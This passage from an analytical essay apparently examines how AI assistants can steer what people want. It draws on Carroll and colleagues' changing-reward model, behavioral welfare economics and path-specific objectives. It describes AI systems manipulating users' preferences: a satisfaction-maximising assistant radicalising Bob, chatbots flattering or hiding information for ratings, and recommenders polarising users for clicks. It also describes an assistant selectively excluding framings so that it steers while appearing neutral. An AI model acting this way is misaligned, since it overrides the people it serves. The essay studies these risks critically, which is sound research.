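A measure of power that Harms proposed in 2024 shows how much this can matter. It is how well things turn out when a person acts on their own values, minus how well they would turn out if the person acted on values drawn at random, with both outcomes judged by the person's own values. Suppose each loan suits half of all principals, and the right loan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant shows everyone the price first, everyone takes the variable loan. Both averages are then 0.5, so principals have no power by this measure.

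Suppose the assistant first asks principals what they care about and opens its presentation with that, and that their answers lead to the right loan nine times in ten. The first average rises to 0.9, which gives them a power of 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. The presentation still determines every decision, but the assistant now chooses the presentation based on the principal's answer. If the assistant's question also determines what principals say they care about, whatever their values, their power falls back to zero. Harms has since abandoned the measure as a goal for AI, because a system that maximised it could ruin the world without lowering its score, but it can still be used to compare two fixed ways of treating people.

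## Whose preferences count when the assistant changes what a person wants?

Choosing a mortgage is a single decision, but an assistant that talks to someone for years can also change what they want from later decisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. An assistant that defers to Alice has to choose which of these instructions to follow.

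The assistant may also have caused the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

### A model of changing preferences

AI researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a *reward function*, which never changes, scores the result. Training looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score over a certain number of steps, called the *horizon*.

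Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward decision process has five parts:

- the possible states of the outside world
- the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how they judge the assistant's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions the assistant can take
- a rule that gives the chance of each new state of the world and of the person, depending on the current ones and the assistant's action
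- a reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function scores every action, including actions the assistant takes while the person is in some other cognitive state. A person can therefore object today to an assistant manipulating them next year, even if they would be happy about it by then.

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions count. Better prediction doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the assistant in the model already knows all the reward functions and how its actions would change which one the person has.

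### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob, the main example, starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the assistant can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Who gives the score | Assistant shows conspiracy content | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
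| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

No policy is best for both Natural Bob and Influenced Bob. Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the assistant always to show it to him, even if he stops being one.

Suppose the assistant maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Natural Bob scores the first piece of content at −100, but influenced Bob scores each later piece at +100. Over *H* steps, showing the content every time gives a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing gives 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing Bob scores higher over three (100 to 30), and the gap grows by 90 with each further step.

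Bob's objection counts once, but his later enjoyment counts at every step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states and a predictable change that cannot be undone. If the influenced person's average score can be higher than the best average possible without influence, then influence is always the best policy over a long enough horizon.

Natural Bob could express a strong objection by lowering his score, but influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. To prevent the influence over 100 steps, natural Bob would have to score the first piece of content below −8,900. Adding their scores also assumes that both use the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, both selves would rather the assistant did nothing, but the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. An assistant that maximises satisfaction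 at each moment therefore influences the person against the wishes of both selves.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant. The table shows what each would lead to if Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | The assistant influences him |
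| Final | Bob as he is at the end | The assistant influences him |
| Initial | Bob as he is at the start | The assistant leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift | Bob as he would have been at each step without the assistant | The assistant leaves him alone |
| Constrained | Bob as he is at each step, but the assistant may not alter how he develops | The assistant leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | The assistant leaves him alone |
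| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguously desirable influence | Every Bob he could become, each comparing the policy with inaction | The assistant leaves him alone |

The *real-time* objective fails for the reasons above. The *final* objective ignores any objection people had before the assistant changed their minds, though it seems sensible because people often judge better in hindsight. It favours influencing Bob even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think training chatbots on human ratings can resemble optimising this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

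The *initial* objective protects Bob only if the assistant starts helping him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, it keeps showing him conspiracy content and draws him back if he loses interest. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because the assistant will have kept his preferences the same. The objective can also keep people in lives they no longer want. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes persuades him to become one, then keeps encouraging him even though he now hates it.

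Under the *natural-shift* objective, the assistant can respect changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The *constrained* objective prevents this by forbidding the assistant to change how a person's cognitive state develops. In most of the paper's examples, this means the assistant can only do nothing. If beliefs count as part of the cognitive state, the constraint also rules out teaching.

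A *myopic* assistant has no reason to turn natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already is one, it will keep him that way. It will also choose clickbait, because people click now and lose trust later. Designers may not know whether a system is myopic. For example, a video site might choose each video by predicting how long the whole visit will last. If the site keeps retraining on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole visit.

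The *privileged* objective works if the designer picks the right reward function, but picking it is the original problem. One candidate is what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to the latent preferences that Sugden criticised.

*Unambiguously desirable influence* allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. The assistant must then choose an allowed policy that cannot be improved for one self without making things worse for another. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. Since the rule allows both, an assistant that can persuade Taylor of either still chooses Taylor's career. In Bob's case, one possible self objects,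 so the rule forbids any influence.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. An objective they didn't compare might also do better.

The paper also makes a broader argument, using the example of an AI personal trainer that can urge a tired person on a couch to exercise. While tired, the person scores being urged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, they score the same actions at +100 and −100. The scores match Bob's, and the actions change the person in the same way, but many people would approve of the trainer and not of the conspiracy content. An objective that depends only on the model's mathematics has to treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, a designer would need to add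 information, such as how the change comes about or whether the person wants help changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about being influenced.

### The baseline of doing nothing

Three of the objectives (natural-shift, constrained and unambiguously desirable influence) compare the assistant's policy with doing nothing. The paper defines influence by the same comparison, so a policy influences someone's preferences if it changes how likely those preferences are to develop in particular ways, compared with an assistant that never acts.

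This baseline is clear enough when the assistant can choose not to act. An app that could send someone political videos unprompted can send none. The baseline is already less clear for a social media feed. Researchers who study how feeds amplify certain posts have used several baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, a different recommendation system and no platform at all.

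When a person has asked an assistant for help, silence is also a response and can change the person's decision. In Armstrong's example, Petrov reacts differently to an AI that never spoke than to one that offers help and then falls silent. "Doing nothing" could mean never speaking, falling silent after offering help, or giving some standard answer.

The choice of baseline can determine which presentations are acceptable. Suppose the principal in the mortgage example could become either cautious and want the fixed-rate loan, or price-minded and want the variable one. The cautious self accepts only presentations that make the variable loan no more likely than the baseline does, while the price-minded self accepts only those that make it no less likely. A presentation therefore satisfies both only if it makes the variable loan as likely as the baseline does.

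If the principal would otherwise have read the bank's risk-first leaflet, that chance is 30 percent, and only the risk-first presentation passes. If they would have seen a price-first advertisement, it is 70 percent, and only the price-first presentation passes. If the chance is 60 percent, none of the three presentations passes, but the assistant still has to answer. The rule therefore favors whatever influence was already there. It still allows improvements that both selves welcome, such as finding the same loans with lower fees.

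Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution where it is especially hard. This advice is more useful to a company deciding whether to launch a product than to an assistant choosing between two opening sentences.

### Earlier and later selves

Parfit describes a version of Alice's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it, whatever he says later. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. She believes that the man she made the promise to no longer exists and so can't release her from it.

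Alice's assistant is in a similar position to the wife, except that the Russian's ideals faded with time and the assistant may have talked Alice out of hers. If the wife had spent years undermining her husband's socialism, it would be hard for her to treat his change of mind as permission. An assistant likewise has more reason to hold to an earlier instruction if its own influence led the person to withdraw it.

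L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that change people's values in ways they can't fully appreciate beforehand, such as becoming a parent. An assistant that predicted perfectly could tell them what they will want afterwards, but they would still have to decide how much those future preferences should matter now.

Paul and Sunstein have pointed out that nudges that change what a person wants are a problem for the test of whether a nudge leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates this with someone who prefers to stay child-free but would come to prefer parenthood after adopting. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of it, so the nudge will pass the test. But he didn't have the aim it served when he was nudged, and the government knew the nudge would give him that aim.

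Pettigrew argues that requiring a person's approval both before and after a nudge also fails, and an invented example shows one way it could. Suppose a man now rates parenthood at 6 and a child-free life at 5. If he adopts, he will rate parenthood at 3 and a child-free life at 2. If he doesn't, he will rate parenthood at 1 and a child-free life at 9. He would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it, but without it he would have had a life he rated at 9 instead of 3. The rule of unambiguously desirable influence would block this nudge, because it also counts the preferences he would have had if he had stayed child-free.

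Pettigrew's own theory combines the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If natural Bob's scores have weight *w* and influenced Bob's have weight 1 − *w*, showing conspiracy content earns 100 − 200*w* per step and doing nothing earns 110*w* − 100. The assistant leaves Bob alone only if *w* is at least 20/31, or about 65 percent, so with equal weights it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

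The theory makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent.

Sometimes a person has no settled earlier view to protect. According to the philosopher Sarah Raskoff, people exercise *formative autonomy* when they settle their preferences by deciding how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be. Someone nudged into law might spend a career in it without ever deciding whether they wanted to. An assistant that resolves a principal's indecision for them may therefore deprive them of the chance to exercise this autonomy, even though it hasn't overruled any preference.

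### Which changes to follow

If an assistant never updates its estimate of what someone wants, it can hold them to a view they have good reason to abandon. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose values change, and finds that people do worse overall when AI systems hold more tightly to their past preferences. It suggests that rapid updates could offset some of this harm. But an assistant that quickly adopts a person's new preferences also quickly adopts any that it caused. If Bob lost interest in conspiracy theories on his own, rapid updating would limit how long the assistant kept acting on his old interest, but it would not stop the assistant from creating that interest.

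For this reason, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why someone's moral judgments have changed. If later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the system should follow them. If people answered without considering all the information, it may be better to ignore the change. This distinction is sensible but difficult to apply when the assistant supplied the information. A principal who now cares more about steady payments may have thought carefully about their finances, read fifty answers that put risk first, or done both.

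New answers may not capture everything that has changed either. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems alter what values such as honesty mean in practice, for example by making it matter whether a person or a machine wrote a text. On this view, retraining on new preferences isn't enough, because people still express them in the old terms. This argument seems too pessimistic for an assistant with a single principal, who can explain in conversation what they now mean by an honest answer. It is more plausible for systems that learn only from ratings or clicks.

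Kanwal and Tran propose that designers judge how a person's preferences change over time instead of obeying the preferences held at one moment. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. They also distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The distinction helps with Alice if she still values her health but wants a burger, because the assistant can point out the conflict and ask her what to do. It helps less if the assistant's months of soothing have changed how much she values her health, because she will then reflect on the burger using the changed values.

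## Could an assistant rely only on choices that survive every framing?

Alice can't easily use her own judgment to check her assistant's influence when the assistant has spent months changing that judgment. Her assistant might instead look for *framing-invariant choices*, which are choices the principal would make under every framing in a specified set. If a principal would take the fixed-rate loan after the risk-first, side-by-side and price-first presentations, then which of the three the assistant shows doesn't affect the decision. Economists developed a version of this idea to judge policies by people's choices even when those choices are inconsistent.

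### Ranking options by what people never choose

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to which option is better. Examples include the default, how the options are presented, and when the person chooses.

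To separate options from ancillary conditions, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option, but the default the person faced would no longer apply, so it is an ancillary condition. New facts, however, can change *X*, which depends on the information available to the person. The method therefore fits the mortgage example, where all three presentations contain the same facts, better than it fits an assistant that selects which facts to mention.

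Bernheim and Rangel write *x* P\* *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any of the situations that count. The person must then choose *x* whenever *x* and *y* are the only options, but may sometimes choose a different option when there are others. P\* therefore never ranks another available option above the one a person picks in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property ranks more pairs of options.

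They also prove that P\* has no cycles. Suppose that *a* P\* *b*, *b* P\* *c* and *c* P\* *a*, and the planner offers the person all three. The person can't choose *a* because *c* is available, and can't choose *b* or *c* for similar reasons. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, and it assumes that the planner knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

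That assumption matters because choices from pairs alone can form a cycle, as when someone picks *a* from {*a*, *b*}, *b* from {*b*, *c*} and *c* from {*a*, *c*}. If the planner also sees the person pick *a* from all three, P\* ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. It doesn't rank *a* against *c*, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. Salant and Rubinstein use a similar relation based only on choices from pairs, in which *x* ranks above *y* if the person picks *x* from the two in every frame. This relation can rank more options than P\*, but it can also contain cycles unless the choices meet further conditions.

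P\* is often incomplete, because one contrary choice leaves two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The shopper may really want no jam, or the number of flavours may have overwhelmed them. Both readings fit the choices, so P\* doesn't rank strawberry jam against nothing.

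### What two defaults can reveal

Researchers usually see each person choose only once, under one framing. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to use such data to learn about the people who would choose the same option under every framing.

Suppose 80 of 100 employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically, while 50 of 100 similar employees join when they have to sign up. If no employee would reject the default in both cases, 50 in 100 would join either way, 20 would stay out either way and 30 would follow the default. Of the 70 who choose consistently, 50 favour joining, or about 71 percent. In general, if a share *s* joins by signing up and a share *t* joins under automatic enrolment, the share of consistent choosers who favour joining is *s*/(*s* + 1 − *t*).

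The method rests on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option people prefer.
- The two groups are alike, as they would be if the employer assigned people at random.
- People who would make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose.
- Nobody moves against the default, by joining only if they have to sign up.

The assumption that consistent people prefer what they choose fails if the same bias affects them under both defaults. For example, someone might stay out of the plan under either default because they give too much weight to having money now.

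If some people move against the default, the formula gives a figure too close to one half. Suppose 10 in 100 employees do this. The totals are still 80 and 50 only if 40 others always join, 10 never join and 40 follow the default. Then 80 percent of the consistent employees favour joining, but the formula still gives 71 percent.

In the original example, the calculation doesn't show what the 30 default-followers prefer, and they may differ from everyone else. An employee who would gain little either way has less reason to fill in a form, so people with weak preferences may be more likely to follow the default. Without further assumptions, the share of all employees who prefer to join could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent.

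One way to learn more is to make the decision easier without changing what people want. Suppose a simpler form raises the number who sign up from 50 to 55 and lowers the number who stay in after automatic enrolment from 80 to 70. Now 85 people choose consistently, up from 70. Only 5 of the 15 new ones, or a third, favour joining, compared with 71 percent of the original 70.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to Madrian and Shea's pension data, where the two enrolment rates were 49.1 and 85.9 percent. Under the four assumptions, 63.2 percent of employees chose consistently, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to join. Estimates of what the other employees prefer depend on how they differ from the consistent ones.

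| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Among similar employees, they are the ones with less at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

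The assumption that the two groups have the same preferences looks doubtful, because groups of employees with more consistent choosers also tended to have more people who preferred to join. Not joining wasn't always a mistake, since employees lost the employer's contributions if they left within two years, and those likely to leave that early were more likely to prefer not to join.

An assistant with perfect prediction would know how each employee would respond, so it wouldn't need these statistics to find out which employees follow the default, but it still wouldn't know what those employees prefer.

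### What the response map leaves out

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask what a planner must know to choose the best framing. They assume that each person has a true preference and that the planner knows how framing distorts it. Even then, seeing the person's choices under every framing may not be enough to identify the best one.

A shopper choosing among four products might be satisfied with either of their two favourites and take whichever of those they see first. A planner who watches enough choices can learn which two products satisfy the shopper. But the shopper's choice between those two depends only on the order, so the planner never learns which one the shopper prefers and can't tell which to show first.

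The planner can do better with a shopper who looks at the second page of search results only when everything on the first is out of stock. Suppose the first page shows *a* and *b*, and the second shows *c* and *d*. By watching the shopper's choices as different products sell out, the planner learns that the shopper prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. If the planner swaps *b* and *d*, it learns that the shopper also prefers *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. So *a* and *c* are the shopper's two favourites and belong on the first page, even though the planner doesn't know which of the two the shopper prefers.

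Benkert and Netzer prove that a planner can find the best framing from enough data only if enough data would also reveal the person's true preference. They also identify a class of cases, such as someone who always accepts the default, in which no amount of data can show that one framing is better than another. In these cases, whatever the person seems to prefer under any given framing could be their true preference.

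The response map contains only the choices a principal would make, not the reasons for them. Suppose a principal would take the fixed-rate loan after the risk-first presentation and the variable one after the price-first presentation. They might truly prefer the fixed loan but be easily tempted by a low price, truly prefer the variable loan but be easily frightened, or have no settled preference. The response map could be the same in all three cases, so even perfect predictions wouldn't let the assistant tell them apart.

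Even when choices can reveal the best framing, the planner may need to see the person choose under many framings. Two or three are enough for the shopper with the search results. But Benkert and Netzer derive an upper limit that corresponds to the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and 720 for six, and some models reach it. An assistant that could simulate the person accurately would not need to observe these choices. Benkert and Netzer also note that the problem becomes simple if there is a neutral framing, for instance because the planner can remove the default, but products always have to appear in some order.

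### A rule for the assistant

Before answering, an assistant could predict the principal's decision under every framing in some set. If the predictions agree, it would use any of the framings and act on the principal's request. If they conflict, it would tell the principal which considerations would lead them to each choice.

If the three mortgage presentations always push in the same direction, as assumed earlier, the person makes the same choice under all three on 60 days in 100. On those days the assistant can rely on that choice, and on the other 40 it has to disclose a conflict. Under this assumption, the percentage of days on which the choices agree is always 100 minus the steering power.

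The assistant should still ask the principal on the 60 days. A prediction that someone would agree to a loan isn't a request for one, and the principal may want to reconsider or choose neither.

On the other 40 days, the assistant has to decide how to describe the conflict. Suppose the principal takes the variable loan on 18 of those days if the assistant explains the risk first, and on 24 if it explains the price first. If explaining the price first never makes the principal reject a loan they would otherwise have taken, the assistant's presentation now settles the decision on 6 days instead of 40. This would be a large improvement, but the numbers are invented and disclosure may work less well in practice.

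Choices that survive every framing can still be bad for the person. Salant and Rubinstein warn that treating choice as a measure of well-being involves a strong assumption. This problem matters less for an assistant whose task is to defer than for a planner who wants to improve people's lives.

The rule also needs very accurate predictions. Suppose a principal would make the same choice under 20 framings, and the assistant predicts each choice correctly 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time, so it would usually report a conflict that doesn't exist. Other errors would hide real conflicts, especially if the assistant missed as many experimental effects as the digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* did.

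Testing one change at a time can also miss conflicts. In an example from Cheung and Masatlioglu, 70 percent of shoppers choose product *a* when a shop highlights nothing. The share falls to 45 percent when the shop highlights either *b* or *c*, and to 10 percent when it highlights both. If highlighting only made a product more attractive, each highlight would draw away 25 percent of shoppers, and both together would draw away at most 50 percent. At least 20 percent would then still choose *a*, so the drop to 10 percent means highlighting must affect some shoppers in another way. Some may stay with *a* under either highlight alone but leave when they see both, and an assistant that tested only one highlight at a time would wrongly count their choice as invariant.

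### More framings, less agreement

Adding a framing to the set can break an agreement among the framings but can't create one. Bernheim and Rangel prove the corresponding result for P\*, which can only lose rankings as more situations count.

Suppose the assistant finds a fourth accurate presentation, which adds no new facts but opens with a vivid picture of a family struggling to pay after rates rise. The principal has a 15 percent chance of taking the variable loan after seeing it. If it pushes in the same direction as the others, the principal now takes the variable loan under every framing on only 15 days, and the fixed loan on 30. The principal's choice is now the same under every framing on 45 days, down from 60, although the principal is no less decided than before.

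Even if each framing is unlikely to change a decision, the chance that at least one will change it grows with the number of framings. If each framing has an independent 2 percent chance of changing a decision, about 13 percent of decisions survive 100 framings and fewer than 2 percent survive 200. Real framings overlap, so the share would probably fall more slowly. Some choices may survive almost any framing, such as preferring the cheaper of two otherwise identical loans.

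An assistant that predicts better can search for the rare framing that would change the principal's mind. Armstrong imagined an AI that can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. If that conversation counts as a framing, no choice survives every framing. A weaker assistant would find more choices that seem to survive, but only because it knows fewer framings that would change them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if every conceivable situation counted, choices might be "essentially useless" as a guide to what is better for someone.

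### Excluding bad framings

Their solution is to leave out some situations, including those that confuse or manipulate the person. They call a situation suspect if the person misunderstands what they are choosing between. For example, someone might pick *x* after hearing two options described, but pick *y* when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read in. It then makes sense to follow the choice of *x*.

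American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't mean they want a car to hit them. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect. The error is in how the person understood the options, not in what they wanted.

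A mortgage assistant could use a similar test and exclude any presentation that leaves the borrower unable to say how a rise in interest rates would affect the cost of each loan. This would rule out presentations that are too confusing to follow, as well as lies about the payments. But a borrower could pass the test after any of the three original presentations, so the test wouldn't remove the conflict between them.

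To get more agreement across presentations, someone has to exclude one that the principal understands. The table shows how the result depends on which presentations count.

| Presentations that count | Days with the variable loan under all of them | Days with the fixed loan under all of them | Days with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Risk-first and side-by-side | 30 | 50 | 20 |
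| Side-by-side and price-first | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Side-by-side only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Original three and the family's story | 15 | 30 | 55 |

Excluding the price-first presentation makes the fixed loan the principal's invariant choice on 20 more days, and excluding the risk-first one does the same for the variable loan. Each exclusion has a plausible defence, since a low starting price can tempt people and a warning about payments can frighten them. An assistant that chose the exclusions after seeing its forecasts could therefore steer the principal while appearing to rely only on invariant choices.

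A majority vote among framings wouldn't solve this. Bernheim and Rangel point out that anyone can produce more variations of a framing, so the number of framings that favor an option means little. A rare framing may also be the one that helps people think most clearly. Keeping only the situations in which the person's choices are coherent wouldn't be enough either, because any single choice is coherent on its own.

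Their more useful suggestion is to check whether including a doubtful situation changes the conclusion. An assistant could then tell the principal that they would probably take the fixed loan after every presentation except the one that opens with the price. The principal could decide whether that exception matters.

### Does the method need hidden preferences?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise preference purification, a broader approach that tries to recover people's latent preferences by removing errors from their choices. They discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks are inconsistent. The doctor estimates how far a special dislike of losses and a distorted sense of probability affected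 the answers, removes both from the model, and follows the preferences that remain. An assistant with a detailed user model could choose a mortgage for the principal in the same way.

It is hard to know which choices are errors. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while those choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the higher price is too high or the lower one too low.

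Removing every reasoning error might not stop framing from affecting a person's choices either. Infante and colleagues ask whether the position of the cream cake in a cafeteria would still affect SuperReasoner, an imaginary man with Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control. Better reasoning would help him add up calories, but it might not help him decide how much he should want cake.

They accept that some cases are easier. If several companies sell the same electricity, it is reasonable to call paying more a mistake. An assistant could likewise point out that a person has chosen the more expensive of two otherwise identical loans. But it has no similar standard for weighing a low starting price against steady payments.

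Infante and colleagues also criticize Bernheim and Rangel. They find P\* "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so many options unranked, and they describe removing suspect situations as a way of purifying choices.

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's own approach, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people, has limitations. Bernheim's 2008 lecture *Behavioral welfare economics*, which has the same title as Sunstein's paper, already contained an important part of the case for P\*. There he agrees that choices may not reveal a person's true well-being. Someone might share a prize equally out of guilt but be happier if somebody else made them keep it all. Offering them the chance to hand over the decision might not reveal this, because they would still feel responsible for the result. Bernheim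 therefore defines welfare directly by what people choose, without first inferring a hidden preference behind the choice. He says one might defend this by arguing that choices are a good proxy for well-being, that a general policy of deferring to them leads to better government, or that they deserve respect in themselves.

This is a good answer for P\* itself. P\* requires no inner rational agent, since it only records which options a person never chooses over others, and it leaves conflicts unresolved instead of treating one side as an error. Removing suspect situations is harder to defend this way, because someone has to decide what counts as misunderstanding. Misunderstanding seems a reasonable ground for discarding the choice of the pedestrian who looks the wrong way, but it gives an assistant no reason to discard either choice of a principal who understands both loans every time but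 chooses differently depending on how they are presented.

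## Can an assistant be trained to gain nothing from changing a person's mind?

Even when an assistant can't work out from a principal's choices which presentation to use, its developers can decide what it gains from the result. For example, they can cancel a commission on variable loans. Rewards that nobody meant as commissions, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings, are harder to deal with because an assistant can also earn those by changing what people think.

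### Finding the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* shows what an AI system can affect and what earns it reward. Each point is a variable, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns reward from clicks. An arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks.

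The designers want the system to find interesting posts, not to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*. Take a system that already earns as much reward as it can. Leave its decision as it is, but give one variable *X* the value it would have had after a different decision *d*. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if this changes its expected reward:

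E[*U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>)] ≠ E[*U*]

Here *U* is the total reward, and *U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>) is the reward when *X* alone responds as if the system had chosen *d*. If several policies are equally good for the system, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

Suppose a user clicks on an apolitical post 50 percent of the time, whatever their opinions. Political posts polarise the user, who clicks on them 40 percent of the time with their original opinions and 60 percent of the time once polarised. The system gets the most clicks by showing political posts. If it showed political posts but the user kept the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones, clicks would fall from 60 to 40 percent. The system therefore has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

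Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. Designers can apply this test before they have any data, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether a particular system with that diagram has it.

The proposed remedy is to change the reward. A separate, frozen model of the user's original opinions predicts whether the user would click, and the system earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the example, political posts now earn 40 and apolitical posts 50, so the system shows apolitical posts. It still gains from finding posts the user would like, but no longer from changing the user. This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. If developers trained it on clicks by people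 the system had already polarised, the reward would include the effect they wanted to remove.

The same path test can also identify what a system intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, say roughly that an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to produce that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. An assistant with no incentive to change the principal's mind can likewise foresee the change without intending it.

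### Scoring an action as if nobody had changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the remedy to systems that act many times in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. The designer removes any gain the system would get from changing these beliefs, instead of rewarding it for producing the right ones.

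A *path-specific objective* does this by counting only some of the paths from an action to the reward. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part of the world would have developed after it. Each action then gets the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed that way and everything else had responded to the action normally.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the robot arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The robot can also push the person into a river, which earns nothing itself but clears the short path. An ordinary robot does this and then takes the short path, for a total of 10.

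If we now treat the person's position as delicate, we score every plan as if the person had stayed on the path. Under this scoring, barging no longer clears the way, so the short path earns 0 and the robot takes the long one, which earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot updates the position it holds fixed and takes the short path. The robot therefore responds to changes in the delicate state but gains nothing by causing them.

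A designer could penalise barging here, but the method is for cases where nobody can write the right penalty. The example also shows the method's limits. The robot has no reason to pull the person out of the river. And if the long path were so narrow that the robot knocked the person in on the way past, it would still take that path, because what happens to the person doesn't affect its score.

### Drift without a motive

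That limit matters in the paper's larger experiment, which simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became slightly more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who clicked visited more often. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders whose users had developed predictable tastes.

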